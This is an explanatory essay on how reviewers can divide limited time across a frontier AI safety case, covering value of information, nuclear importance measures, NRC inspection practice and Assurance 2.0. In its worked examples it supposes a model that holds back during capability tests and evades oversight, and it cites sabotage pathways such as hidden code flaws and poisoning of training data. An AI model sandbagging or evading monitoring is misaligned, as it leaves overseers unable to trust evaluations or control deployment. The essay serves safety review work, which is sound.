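# How to divide limited review effort across an AI safety case

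## What a safety case contains and why reviewers must choose what to check

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Reviewers seldom have time to check everything, and they do not know beforehand which part the conclusion depends on.

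A safety case has to argue from test results to an outcome, not just report the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the scope in which the case is valid, the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A developer may run every recommended test and still not show that the risk is acceptable, so a reviewer has to do more than confirm that the tests took place.

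In their sketch of a case for a current model, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope covers who can reach the model (anyone with a free account) and how it is monitored (an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff). The case relies on an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. The evidence includes test reports, expert advice on which capability levels are dangerous, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The case also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, and the developer must write a new case once the model has used up that allowance.

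### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Safety cases made companies responsible for that assessment. In several industries, including nuclear power and rail, a regulator must now approve the safety case before granting a licence. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

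Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics have long complained that they give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and to review.

The idea reached frontier AI in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a programme of safety case sketches the same year, taking its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written some version of the idea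 into their safety policies. In 2025 Anthropic made a full attempt, publishing a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called it the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

Safety engineers have doubts about how safety cases have been adapted for AI. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They point out that planes are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one step in the argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for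 AI Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the technology. Engineers specify an aircraft control system before they build it, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it. A company that builds on another firm's model also may not be told when the supplier changes it. On either account, the reviewer of an AI safety case relies heavily on tests of the finished model.

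### How the parts fit together

The top claim of a safety case is the conclusion that the developer wants to establish. Below it are narrower claims, each either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". The bottom level is evidence, which includes test results, expert judgements and records of use. An inference step links each level to the one above it, giving the reasoning that is meant to show how the lower level supports the higher.

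Inference steps are easy to overlook because they often go unstated. Feakins and colleagues found an example in a published template for cyberattack risk, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer could confirm every test score in such a safety case without considering whether the scores bear on the claim.

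An assumption is anything a case takes as true without support, whether or not anyone has written it down. A typical one is that the people testing the model were as inventive as the people who will attack it. A component is any claim, assumption, inference step or piece of evidence that a reviewer could examine. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, a leak of the test set into the training data is a defeater for the test scores. The developer may be able to remove it by rerunning the test with new questions. If not, the developer can assess the defeater and openly accept it, leaving it in the case as a residual doubt.

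How much a single fault matters depends on how the components join. Some arguments need all of their components. The inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe has six:

- a red team has identified ways in which users or the model could cause a catastrophe;
- the team has designed substitute tasks that a model would have to manage in order to carry out any of them;
- the model fails those tasks even after extra training aimed at them;
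- that extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has;
- the model will go on failing them for as long as it is in use;
- the red team is good enough, compared with real attackers and with the model itself, at thinking up ways to cause harm.

If any one of these is false, the argument fails. If six components each hold independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all six hold is about 0.74. The weak component may also be one that no test result can settle. Clymer and colleagues single out the last item as hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy.

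Anthropic's pilot report had the same all-or-nothing structure at a higher level. It covered nine separate pathways to sabotage, including hidden flaws in code and the poisoning of future models' training data, according to a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The overall risk is low only if the risk from every pathway is low.

Other arguments offer separate lines of support, and one sound line is enough. A developer might argue both that human and automated oversight would stop any harmful action and that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the oversight turns out to be poor, the inability argument may still support the conclusion. Engineers build in this redundancy on purpose, but it makes the reviewer's job harder, because whether a serious fault in one line changes the conclusion depends on how good the other line is. A component is load-bearing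 if its failure would reverse the conclusion, and when support is redundant, reviewers can't identify the load-bearing components by examining each one separately.

### Who reviews AI safety cases in late 2026

Much of the review starts inside the companies. Buhl and colleagues recommend that one team write the case and another evaluate it before it reaches the leadership. Anthropic's pilot report went to both an internal review team and METR.

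Non-profits have the longest record among outside reviewers. METR is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, although the same companies have given it model access and free usage. The access these reviewers get varies a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It wants outsiders to do this work partly because it cannot publish all the evidence, some of which could help malicious actors.

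Governments have their own institutes. AISI's programme has included informal evaluation and red-teaming of safety case sketches. The American institute, a division of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its independence came into question in November 2026, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

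Commercial auditors are about to join them. In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their task is to "monitor model safety", with no mention of safety cases, so it is unclear how far they will work from a written argument, if at all.

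All of these reviewers have a lot to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and that almost all of it is meaningfully new. Reviewers can therefore skip little of it on the grounds that someone checked it last time.

### The problem, stated exactly

A reviewer has a fixed number of days, B. Examining component *i* takes *c* days and, if the component is faulty, uncovers the fault with probability *d*; both values vary by component. The reviewer chooses and carries out a set of checks that take at most B days in total. The decision is then whether to deploy the system or withhold it.

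The probability *d* matters because a clean result is stronger evidence when the check was more likely to find a fault. AISI makes a similar point about red teams, whose failure to break a safeguard is reassuring only if there is reason to think they are capable and well motivated. Suppose a component holds with probability 0.80, and a check would catch a fault half the time (*d* = 0.5) and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then raises the probability to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5), or about 0.89, which leaves a probability of about 0.11 that the component does not hold.

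A small example lets us compare ways of spending review time. A developer wants to deploy a model, and the safety case's top claim is that the model will not cause serious harm in that deployment. The case has four components.

| Component | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| T | The list of threats is complete | 0.90 |
| M | Oversight of the model works | 0.85 |
| S | The developer recorded the test scores correctly | 0.98 |
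| E | The model performed at its full ability in the tests | 0.80 |

The case always needs T to hold, because neither the oversight nor the tests address a threat that nobody listed. It also needs either working oversight or good test evidence. The test evidence is good only if both S and E hold, since even a correctly recorded score is weak evidence about a model that was holding back.

If the components are independent, the test evidence is good with probability 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. Both lines of support fail with probability 0.15 × 0.216, or about 0.032, so at least one holds with probability 0.968. Multiplying by 0.90 for the list of threats gives 0.871 for the whole case.

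A correct deployment is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −4, and withholding is worth 0. If the case holds with probability *p*, deploying is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.80. The developer should deploy at 0.871, for an expected gain of about 0.35, but the margin is small. If the reviewer learned that the oversight did not work, the probability would fall to 0.90 × 0.784, about 0.71, and the developer should withhold. The decision therefore depends on M, even though the case has a second line of support.

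The numbers are meant to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe a real model. A penalty of 4 is low for this field. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. If a failed case meant a catastrophe, that limit would correspond to a penalty of 999.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this set-up. A model that held back during the tests might also be able to evade oversight, and M and E would then fail together. This is a shared cause, a single fact that makes several apparently separate components fail at once. In the worst case, the test evidence is bad whenever the oversight fails, so the second line of support adds nothing. The whole case then holds with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is below the threshold, so the decision changes even though each component is as likely to hold as before.

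There are five main views on how the reviewer should spend the days. The first is to put probabilities on the components, much as the example does, and check those where a finding would most change the decision. Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, has reviewers examine every component, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. A third approach starts with what the written case leaves out, such as missing threats and unstated assumptions, because checking only what is written cannot find them. A fourth is to choose some of the checks at random, since a developer who cannot predict them has reason to keep the whole case in order. The fifth is to let an informed opponent choose what to check. The opponent looks for the weakest points and builds a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough.

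## Spending effort where a finding would most change the decision

Decision analysts start with the decision the review will inform, here whether to deploy the model or withhold it. For each possible check, they work out how likely the result is to change that decision and how much better the new decision would be. Together these give the check's value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the result before making it.

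The theory is much older than AI safety cases. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), first published in 1961, to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in ordinary sampling problems, where someone has to decide how much data to pay for. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard worked out what a company preparing a sealed bid should pay to learn its own costs or its rivals' offers. Health economists later used the same calculations to decide which uncertainties about a treatment deserve more research.

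The case for applying these methods to safety reviews is that a reviewer cannot avoid the judgements they call for. Someone who spends two weeks on test scores and an afternoon on the list of threats has in effect judged that a fault in the scores is more likely or would do more damage. Writing down the probabilities and the stakes lets others challenge that judgement. If the numbers fairly reflect what the reviewer believes, the method also picks the plan that does best on average for the days available.

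Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, point out that most sensitivity measures only rank the uncertain inputs, whereas information value can put a sum in euros on removing the uncertainty in one of them. A reviewer can compare that sum with the cost of the work and stop when no remaining check is worth its cost. Griffin and Claxton (2007), in *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information About Parameters*, would make this comparison for the whole problem first, because if removing all the uncertainty would be worth less than the research costs, there is no need to ask which part to study.

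### What a check is worth

Write *a* for the action (deploy or withhold), *x* for the true state of all the components, and U(*a*, *x*) for the payoff. A developer who has to decide now picks the action with the highest average payoff. Someone who knew *x* would pick the best action for each state. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference:

EVPI = mean[ maxₐ U(*a*, *x*) ] − maxₐ mean[ U(*a*, *x*) ]

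The example's case rests on the threat list (T), oversight (M), the recorded scores (S) and the model's full ability in the tests (E), and it holds with probability 0.871. Deploying now is worth 0.354 on average. With perfect information, the developer would deploy only when the case holds, which is worth 0.871 on average. The difference, 0.517, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no review can be worth more than that. The University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* covers this bound.

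A reviewer usually learns about one component at a time. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms*, give the formula for that situation. If *x*ᵢ is the state of component *i*, perfect knowledge of it is worth

EVPI(*i*) = mean over *x*ᵢ { maxₐ mean[ U(*a*, *x*) given *x*ᵢ ] } − maxₐ mean[ U(*a*, *x*) ]

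The inner average covers everything still uncertain once the reviewer knows *x*ᵢ. The developer then chooses, and the outer average covers the answers the reviewer might get.

For T, there is a 0.10 probability that the list of threats is incomplete, in which case the safety case fails and deploying causes a loss of 4. Finding this out in time therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.40. If the list is complete, the developer deploys as planned, and the check doesn't change the decision.

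The other three work the same way with smaller losses. If oversight does not work, the case holds with probability 0.706, and deploying anyway is worth −0.47. Multiplying that loss by the 0.15 chance of the fault gives 0.071. A failure of either S or E leaves the case at 0.765, where deploying is worth −0.175. The two differ only in how likely they are to fail, 0.02 against 0.20. Suppose the checks take 20, 15, 0.5 and 10 days:

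| Component | Value of perfect knowledge | Days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (threat list) | 0.40 | 20 | 0.020 |
| M (oversight) | 0.071 | 15 | 0.0047 |
| S (recorded scores) | 0.0035 | 0.5 | 0.0070 |
| E (full ability) | 0.035 | 10 | 0.0035 |

S is the least valuable to know, but it ranks above M and E once the reviewer considers how many days each takes to check. A clerical check that takes a morning can therefore deserve priority over a two-week investigation.

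Ranking by value per day can mislead when the checks are long compared with the time available. A reviewer with 15 days has no time for T. A reviewer who follows the ranking would check S first, which leaves 14.5 days, too few for M, and then check E. S and E together are worth about 0.038, whereas spending all 15 days on M is worth 0.071.

Real checks miss things. Let *r* be the result of an imperfect check. Its value has the same form, with the result in place of the truth:

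value of the check = mean over *r* { maxₐ mean[ U(*a*, *x*) given *r* ] } − maxₐ mean[ U(*a*, *x*) ]

Suppose a check of T finds an existing gap in the list 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The probability that it finds a gap is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and finding one saves 4, so the check is worth 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. A clean result raises the probability that the list is complete from 0.90 to about 0.96, and the developer deploys with somewhat better reason.

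Even a low false-alarm rate can make a check useless. After an alarm about E, the developer should withhold only if the probability that E holds has dropped below about 0.26. Suppose a check catches 60% of the cases in which the model held back. If it also raises an alarm in more than about 5% of the cases in which the model did its best, an alarm won't lower the probability that far, and the developer would deploy whatever the result.

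### Choosing the checks one after another

Information that does not change a decision has no value for that decision. This is the part of the theory that reviewers are most likely to resist, because it means leaving known weaknesses alone when investigating them would not change the decision. It also means that the value of a check depends on what the reviewer has already found.

Suppose the reviewer checks T first and confirms that the list is complete. The case now holds with probability 0.968. If S or E turned out to be false, the probability would drop to 0.85, still above the threshold of 0.80, so neither check alone can change the decision. A reviewer who had fixed the order at the start would go on to S, the second-best check per day, for no benefit. If T had failed, the reviewer would have no reason to check anything else until the developer had repaired the list.

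Looking only one check ahead can also undervalue a check. With T confirmed, perfect knowledge of M alone is worth only 0.012. But a reviewer who found that oversight did not work could then check E, and a good result there would justify deploying after all. With that option included, the two checks together are worth 0.12. Their order doesn't affect this value, but starting with E takes 13 days on average and starting with M takes 16.5, because a good result on E usually makes checking M unnecessary. E is therefore the best first check, even though it would be worth nothing by itself. A check should count as unable to change the decision only if it also cannot change what to examine next.

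The effect is larger when the stakes are closer to those of frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk implies a penalty of 999, so the developer should deploy only if the case holds with probability above 0.999. Confirming T raises that probability to 0.968, and confirming M raises it to 0.90. No single check reaches the threshold, so each of the four is worth nothing alone. Confirming both T and M would establish whether the case holds, and the option to do both is worth 0.765. That figure assumes perfect checks. After a clean result from the 60% check, T holds with a probability of only 0.96, and the developer should still withhold deployment. At these stakes a reviewer has to value whole programmes of checks, because a quick look at the most promising component can't justify deployment.

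Shared causes also change the ranking, so a reviewer who gets every individual probability right can still spend time in the wrong place by missing one connection. Brennan and colleagues point out that learning one quantity usually tells you something about the others, so the inner average has to use the updated probabilities. In their case studies, fairly small correlations made a popular shortcut that ignores this substantially inaccurate. Suppose oversight fails only when the model also held back in the tests, so that the developer's starting position is to withhold. Perfect knowledge is then worth 0.225 for T, 0.425 for M and 0.40 for E. The check on whether the model held back, which ranked last in value per day when the components were independent, now ranks first.

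These sums are impractical to do by hand for a case with dozens of connected components. Brennan and colleagues describe a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws a possible answer for the component under study. For each answer, the inner loop draws many possible states of the rest of the case and averages the payoff of each action. The program then picks the action with the higher average. Too few draws in the inner loop exaggerate the value of checking, because picking the larger of two noisy averages favours whichever one is too high by chance.

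### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers have a cheaper substitute that needs no payoffs. An importance measure is a number that says how much the calculated risk depends on one component. In the example the calculated risk is the probability that the case fails, 1 − 0.871 = 0.129. Three measures are common:

- Birnbaum importance is the risk if the component fails minus the risk if it holds.
- Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component fails divided by the present risk.
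- Fussell-Vesely importance is, roughly, the share of the present risk that would disappear if the component were certain to hold.

Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, lists focusing reviews among their uses and cautions that the literature does not always define them consistently. For the four components they come to:

| Component | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
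|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.968 | 7.74 | 0.749 |
| M | 0.194 | 2.28 | 0.226 |
| S | 0.108 | 1.82 | 0.017 |
| E | 0.132 | 1.82 | 0.205 |

S and E have the same risk achievement worth because the test evidence is bad if either one fails. Their Fussell-Vesely importance differs by a factor of twelve because S very likely holds already, so making it certain would remove hardly any risk. A reviewer should therefore confirm S quickly, take some care that later changes don't undermine it, and spend more effort investigating E, which accounts for a fifth of the present risk.

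Comparing the measures also helps when the reviewer distrusts the developer's numbers. If the probability that the scores are correct were 0.80 instead of 0.98, the Fussell-Vesely importance of S would rise from 0.017 to 0.145, while its risk achievement worth would fall only from 1.82 to 1.58. The damage from a failure does not depend on how likely the developer thinks the failure is, so a high risk achievement worth is a reason to review even a component that everyone calls safe.

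*Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) notes that importance measures do not tell an analyst whether an event can change the overall decision. In the example, once the reviewer has confirmed T, E can no longer change the decision, yet its risk achievement worth rises from 1.82 to 4.63 because the same loss of test evidence is now large relative to a much smaller total risk.

Borgonovo and Cillo fill the gap by combining the ordinary measures with the present risk and the acceptable level of risk. In the example, the developer should deploy as long as the risk is below 0.20. A component's failure can therefore reverse a decision to deploy only if the component's risk achievement worth multiplied by the present risk exceeds 0.20. At the start, the worth must be above 1.55, and all four components qualify. After T is confirmed, it must be above 6.2, and only M qualifies. The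 correction takes almost no work to calculate, but someone has to say what level of risk is acceptable. Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, argue that the distinction matters particularly at the design stage, when people are deciding whether to accept the system at all. A review before release faces much the same question.

### How nuclear inspectors use them

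The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned some of the early work, including a report by Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) that defined separate measures for a feature's importance in reducing risk further and its importance in keeping risk at its present level. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) proposed using such measures to set inspection priorities.

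The NRC now does this routinely. Risk information helps determine how often its inspectors return to an area, how many items they examine there and how long they spend (NRC, 2024). They choose the items partly by importance. The NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) gives priority to equipment and operator actions with a risk achievement worth of at least 1.3. It also gives priority to those with a risk reduction worth (the factor by which risk falls if the component always works) of at least 1.005, or a Birnbaum importance of at least one in a million per year, measured as added frequency of reactor core damage.

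Inspection time is limited enough that the choice of what to examine matters. The NRC's previous procedure allowed about 420 hours per site every four years. The *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), which replaced it and has been in force since July, gives two or three people 175 to 210 hours every three years. A full examination of one system or component takes about 44 hours by the planning estimate, so the team can examine four in a plant that has thousands.

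The NRC's *Reactor Safety* (2026) has inspectors start with a ranking from the plant's risk model and then add items from operating experience at that plant and others. They have to watch for changes too, since taking one pump out of service for maintenance can make another one critical. The procedure also encourages them to choose combinations of equipment that belong to the same accident sequence, because a fault in only one of several redundant sets often counts as having very low significance. Choosing equipment this way is like valuing M and E as a pair.

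In at least one programme, the NRC came close to ranking checks by their value of information. According to Nuclear Engineering International, when the NRC set priorities for inspecting the construction of new reactors, it ranked each item by how much assurance an inspection would provide, using importance measures as one input. An important item might therefore rank low if inspecting it would reveal little.

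In a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components can matter even when no single component in it does. The committee also called the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary, and found that plants were using different cut-offs whose relation to the actual risk was unknown. One rule put a component in the highest class if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if either figure was very large. By that rule, E would be in the highest class and S would not. If the cut-off for risk achievement worth were 1.8, both would be. The committee had more confidence in the expert panel that makes the final classification, provided the panel knows the measures' limits.

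To copy the NRC's approach, a reviewer would first need a risk model, which AI safety cases seldom include. The arithmetic is easy to apply to AI, but it requires probabilities, and people disagree about whether reviewers can supply them.

### Ranking the doubts in an AI safety case

The most detailed adaptation to AI ranks defeaters. It comes from Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, who were working within Assurance 2.0. Their example concerns the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. The safety case claims that, if a novel type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this:

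- monitoring detects every novel attack within one day;
- staff revise the safety case within five days of the detection;
- the company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The argument also needs these steps to follow one another without delay.

Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters. D1 is historical evidence that novel attacks made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. D2 is evidence that people under pressure to keep the system online do not follow the shutdown protocol.

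Under their procedure, the team first looks at defeaters that could break a step in the reasoning. These come before doubts about evidence because a broken step leaves the conclusion unsupported however good the data are. The team then looks at defeaters that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if correct. Big changes can make earlier analysis obsolete, so finding out early that they are needed avoids wasted work. Neither D1 nor D2 takes priority on either ground, so the team scores the remaining defeaters numerically.

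The score has three inputs, each between 0 and 1. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if the team refutes the defeater. Probability is the chance that the team will instead sustain it, which means finding that the doubt is justified. Effort is a rough judgement of the work needed to settle the question. Each input has a weight (*w*), which the team fixes in advance:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort)

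Barrett and colleagues calculate the impact by working up from the evidence. They assign illustrative confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 to the three supporting claims and 0.80 to the assumption of no delay. Multiplying the four gives a confidence of 0.17 in the seven-day claim. Refuting D1 would raise confidence in the first supporting claim to 0.68 and in the seven-day claim to 0.25, an impact of 0.08. Refuting D2 would raise confidence in the third supporting claim to 0.63 and in the seven-day claim to 0.20, an impact of 0.03.

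| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: staff do not follow the shutdown protocol | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team should investigate D1 first. It is more likely to be justified, matters more and takes less work, so almost any sensible rule would rank it first.

The formula seems less sound when probability and impact diverge, because it adds them, whereas the value of information depends on their product. A defeater with a probability of 0.90, an impact of zero and an effort of 0.5 would score 1.8 and rank ahead of D1, although settling it would tell the decision-maker nothing useful. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact figures are about a tenth the size of the probabilities and advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.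 Changing the weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The weight on effort divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking and can't make a hard-pressed team favour quick checks more strongly, which is what Barrett and colleagues intend it to do.

In the four-component example, if we treat each possible failure as a defeater and scale effort to the number of days, the score ranks S first, then E, M and T. Value of information ranks T first by a wide margin. The procedure's earlier steps would probably still give T priority, because a gap in the list of threats would force a large change to the argument. But the most important choice would then come from those steps, and the score would only rank the remaining components.

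Barrett and colleagues' ranking decides only which defeaters the team addresses first, because under Assurance 2.0 a case is incomplete until the team has refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A good order reveals show-stoppers sooner and, for a system already in use, shortens the time that people are exposed to a fault. A mistake in the order causes some delay. An outside reviewer with a fixed number of days, however, may never reach the bottom of the list, and needs a ranking good enough to justify leaving those items unexamined.

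The score also assumes that the defeaters are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt will be true of frontier AI. One evaluation may settle two defeaters at once. Sustaining one defeater may make another more likely, or force a redesign that makes the other irrelevant. They suggest that some defeaters may need to be assessed as a group, but leave the method to later work.

### Faults that nobody has listed

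All these rankings start from a list of components, which the developer has usually written. A threat or assumption missing from the list gets no probability or score, and its absence also distorts the scores of the listed components. The NRC's advisory committee gave the example of plant models that cover fires, shutdown periods or human performance incompletely, and so misstate the importance of the equipment they include.

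Practitioners of these methods know this and add to the list by other means. The NRC's inspectors use expert panels' rankings for equipment that the plant's model does not fully represent. They also consider safety margins and look for complex designs in which a single error could disable redundant equipment. Barrett and colleagues want developers to write an explicit claim of completeness wherever an argument depends on having identified every relevant case. T is such a claim, and it turned out to be the most valuable component to check.

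A decision analyst can also treat the search for omissions as another check and estimate its value. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the case contains a fatal fault that none of the four components covers. The probability that the case holds then drops from 0.871 to 0.827. Learning for certain whether such a fault exists would be worth 0.20. A ten-day search with a 50% chance of finding the fault, if it exists, would be worth 0.10, or 0.010 per day. That puts the search behind T and S but ahead of M and E. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that the method cannot account for omissions.

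It has a stronger point about where the 5% comes from. The written case offers little help in estimating the chance of an unanticipated fault. If that chance were a little over 8%, the probability that the case holds would fall below 0.80, and the developer should withhold even if the review found nothing further. A reviewer who cannot tell 5% from 10% therefore starts without knowing which way the decision should go, and ranking the listed components more carefully will not help with that. The search for omissions has to begin before the ranking is final, because each one found adds a component and can change the value of checking the others.

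## Examining every component, with rigour set by the possible harm

Assurance engineers, who write and review safety cases in the older industries, tend to regard a case as unfinished while it has an open defeater, meaning an unresolved reason to doubt the argument. A reviewer can rank the doubts to decide which to address first, but the ranking doesn't justify approving the system while the lowest-ranked doubts remain open.

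The arithmetic supports examining every component when the stakes are high and the argument needs all its parts. Suppose a reviewer confirms five of the six conditions in Clymer and colleagues' inability argument and gives the sixth, which looks fine, a probability of 0.95 without examining it. The whole argument then holds with probability 0.95. For the argument to reach the 0.999 implied by a one-in-a-thousand limit on the chance of catastrophe, the six conditions would have to average about 0.9998 each, a level of confidence that a quick look can't justify.

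Engineers can also object that a ranking depends on probabilities for components that nobody has examined. In the four-component example, doubts about the recorded test scores (S) count for little only because someone put the probability that they are accurate at 0.98. If the developer supplied that figure, a reviewer who relies on it lets the developer choose what the review leaves out.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

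Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out the most developed version of this approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen conventional safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. They call the goal indefeasible confidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), whose reviewers used the method, defines this as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

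The reviewer begins with the reasoning. Each step should be as close to deductive as possible, where a deductive step is one whose upper claim must be true if the lower claims are. A step that only makes the upper claim more likely is a last resort. Making a step deductive usually takes a side condition, an extra claim that explains why the step is valid in this setting. In Barrett and colleagues' cyberattack example, the three deadlines limit the total time to seven days only if no time passes between the stages. Without this side condition, staff could meet all three deadlines and still take nine days.

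The same example shows why soundness comes before confidence. Without the assumption of no delay, the illustrative confidences multiply to 0.22 instead of 0.17. That 0.22 is only confidence that staff meet all three deadlines, not confidence in the seven-day claim. Better data on detection would not have revealed the missing assumption, which a careful reader could find in an afternoon without any data.

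Once the reasoning is sound, the reviewer weighs the evidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this stage as applying "confirmation measures" based on subjective probabilities. The reviewer asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model that can't carry out an attack fails the test 95% of the time, while a capable model fails 50% of the time because the testers don't draw out its full ability. A failed test then favours inability by less than two to one. If better testing cut the capable model's failure rate to 5%, a failed test would favour inability by nineteen to one. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby do not think any single measurement can express confidence in a whole case.

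The method saves effort mainly by reusing theories. A theory here is a self-contained account of one assurance technique, with the argument for why it works and the conditions it needs. For example, engineers could argue once that a certain kind of red-teaming reveals what a model can do, and later reviewers would check only that the theory fits the new setting and that the developer met its conditions. Frontier AI has few theories to reuse so far, and the DeepMind case cited none from outside.

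The reviewer also searches for defeaters throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give reason to doubt it without showing that it is false. A successful attack by the model would rebut the claim that it is incapable of one, while a leaked test set would undercut that claim. Searching for both kinds, sometimes by building a counter-case, is meant to offset the tendency to look only for support.

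Assurance 2.0 is closer to value of information than it first appears, because it treats a doubt as important only if it could change the conclusion. In the four-component example, once the reviewer has confirmed the threat list (T), a fault in S alone or in the model's effort during the tests (E) alone would not reverse the decision. A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 could therefore accept a doubt about either one, but only after examining it well enough to say why it is tolerable. A decision analyst might never look at it.

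Reviewers still have to judge which doubts are small enough to accept. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 leaves thresholds to practitioners, and that its rule for weighing evidence is to ignore a minor residual doubt. This is reasonable for one doubt, but a reviewer who accepts ten independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of being serious, accepts a nearly 10% chance that at least one is serious.

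### Counting doubts and defending links

Eliminative argumentation measures confidence in a claim by how many doubts about it have been removed. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein created the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The developer lists the reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate them one by one. Confidence is then expressed as a "Baconian probability", written *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number of defeaters resolved and *y* the number listed. A case with ten defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10.

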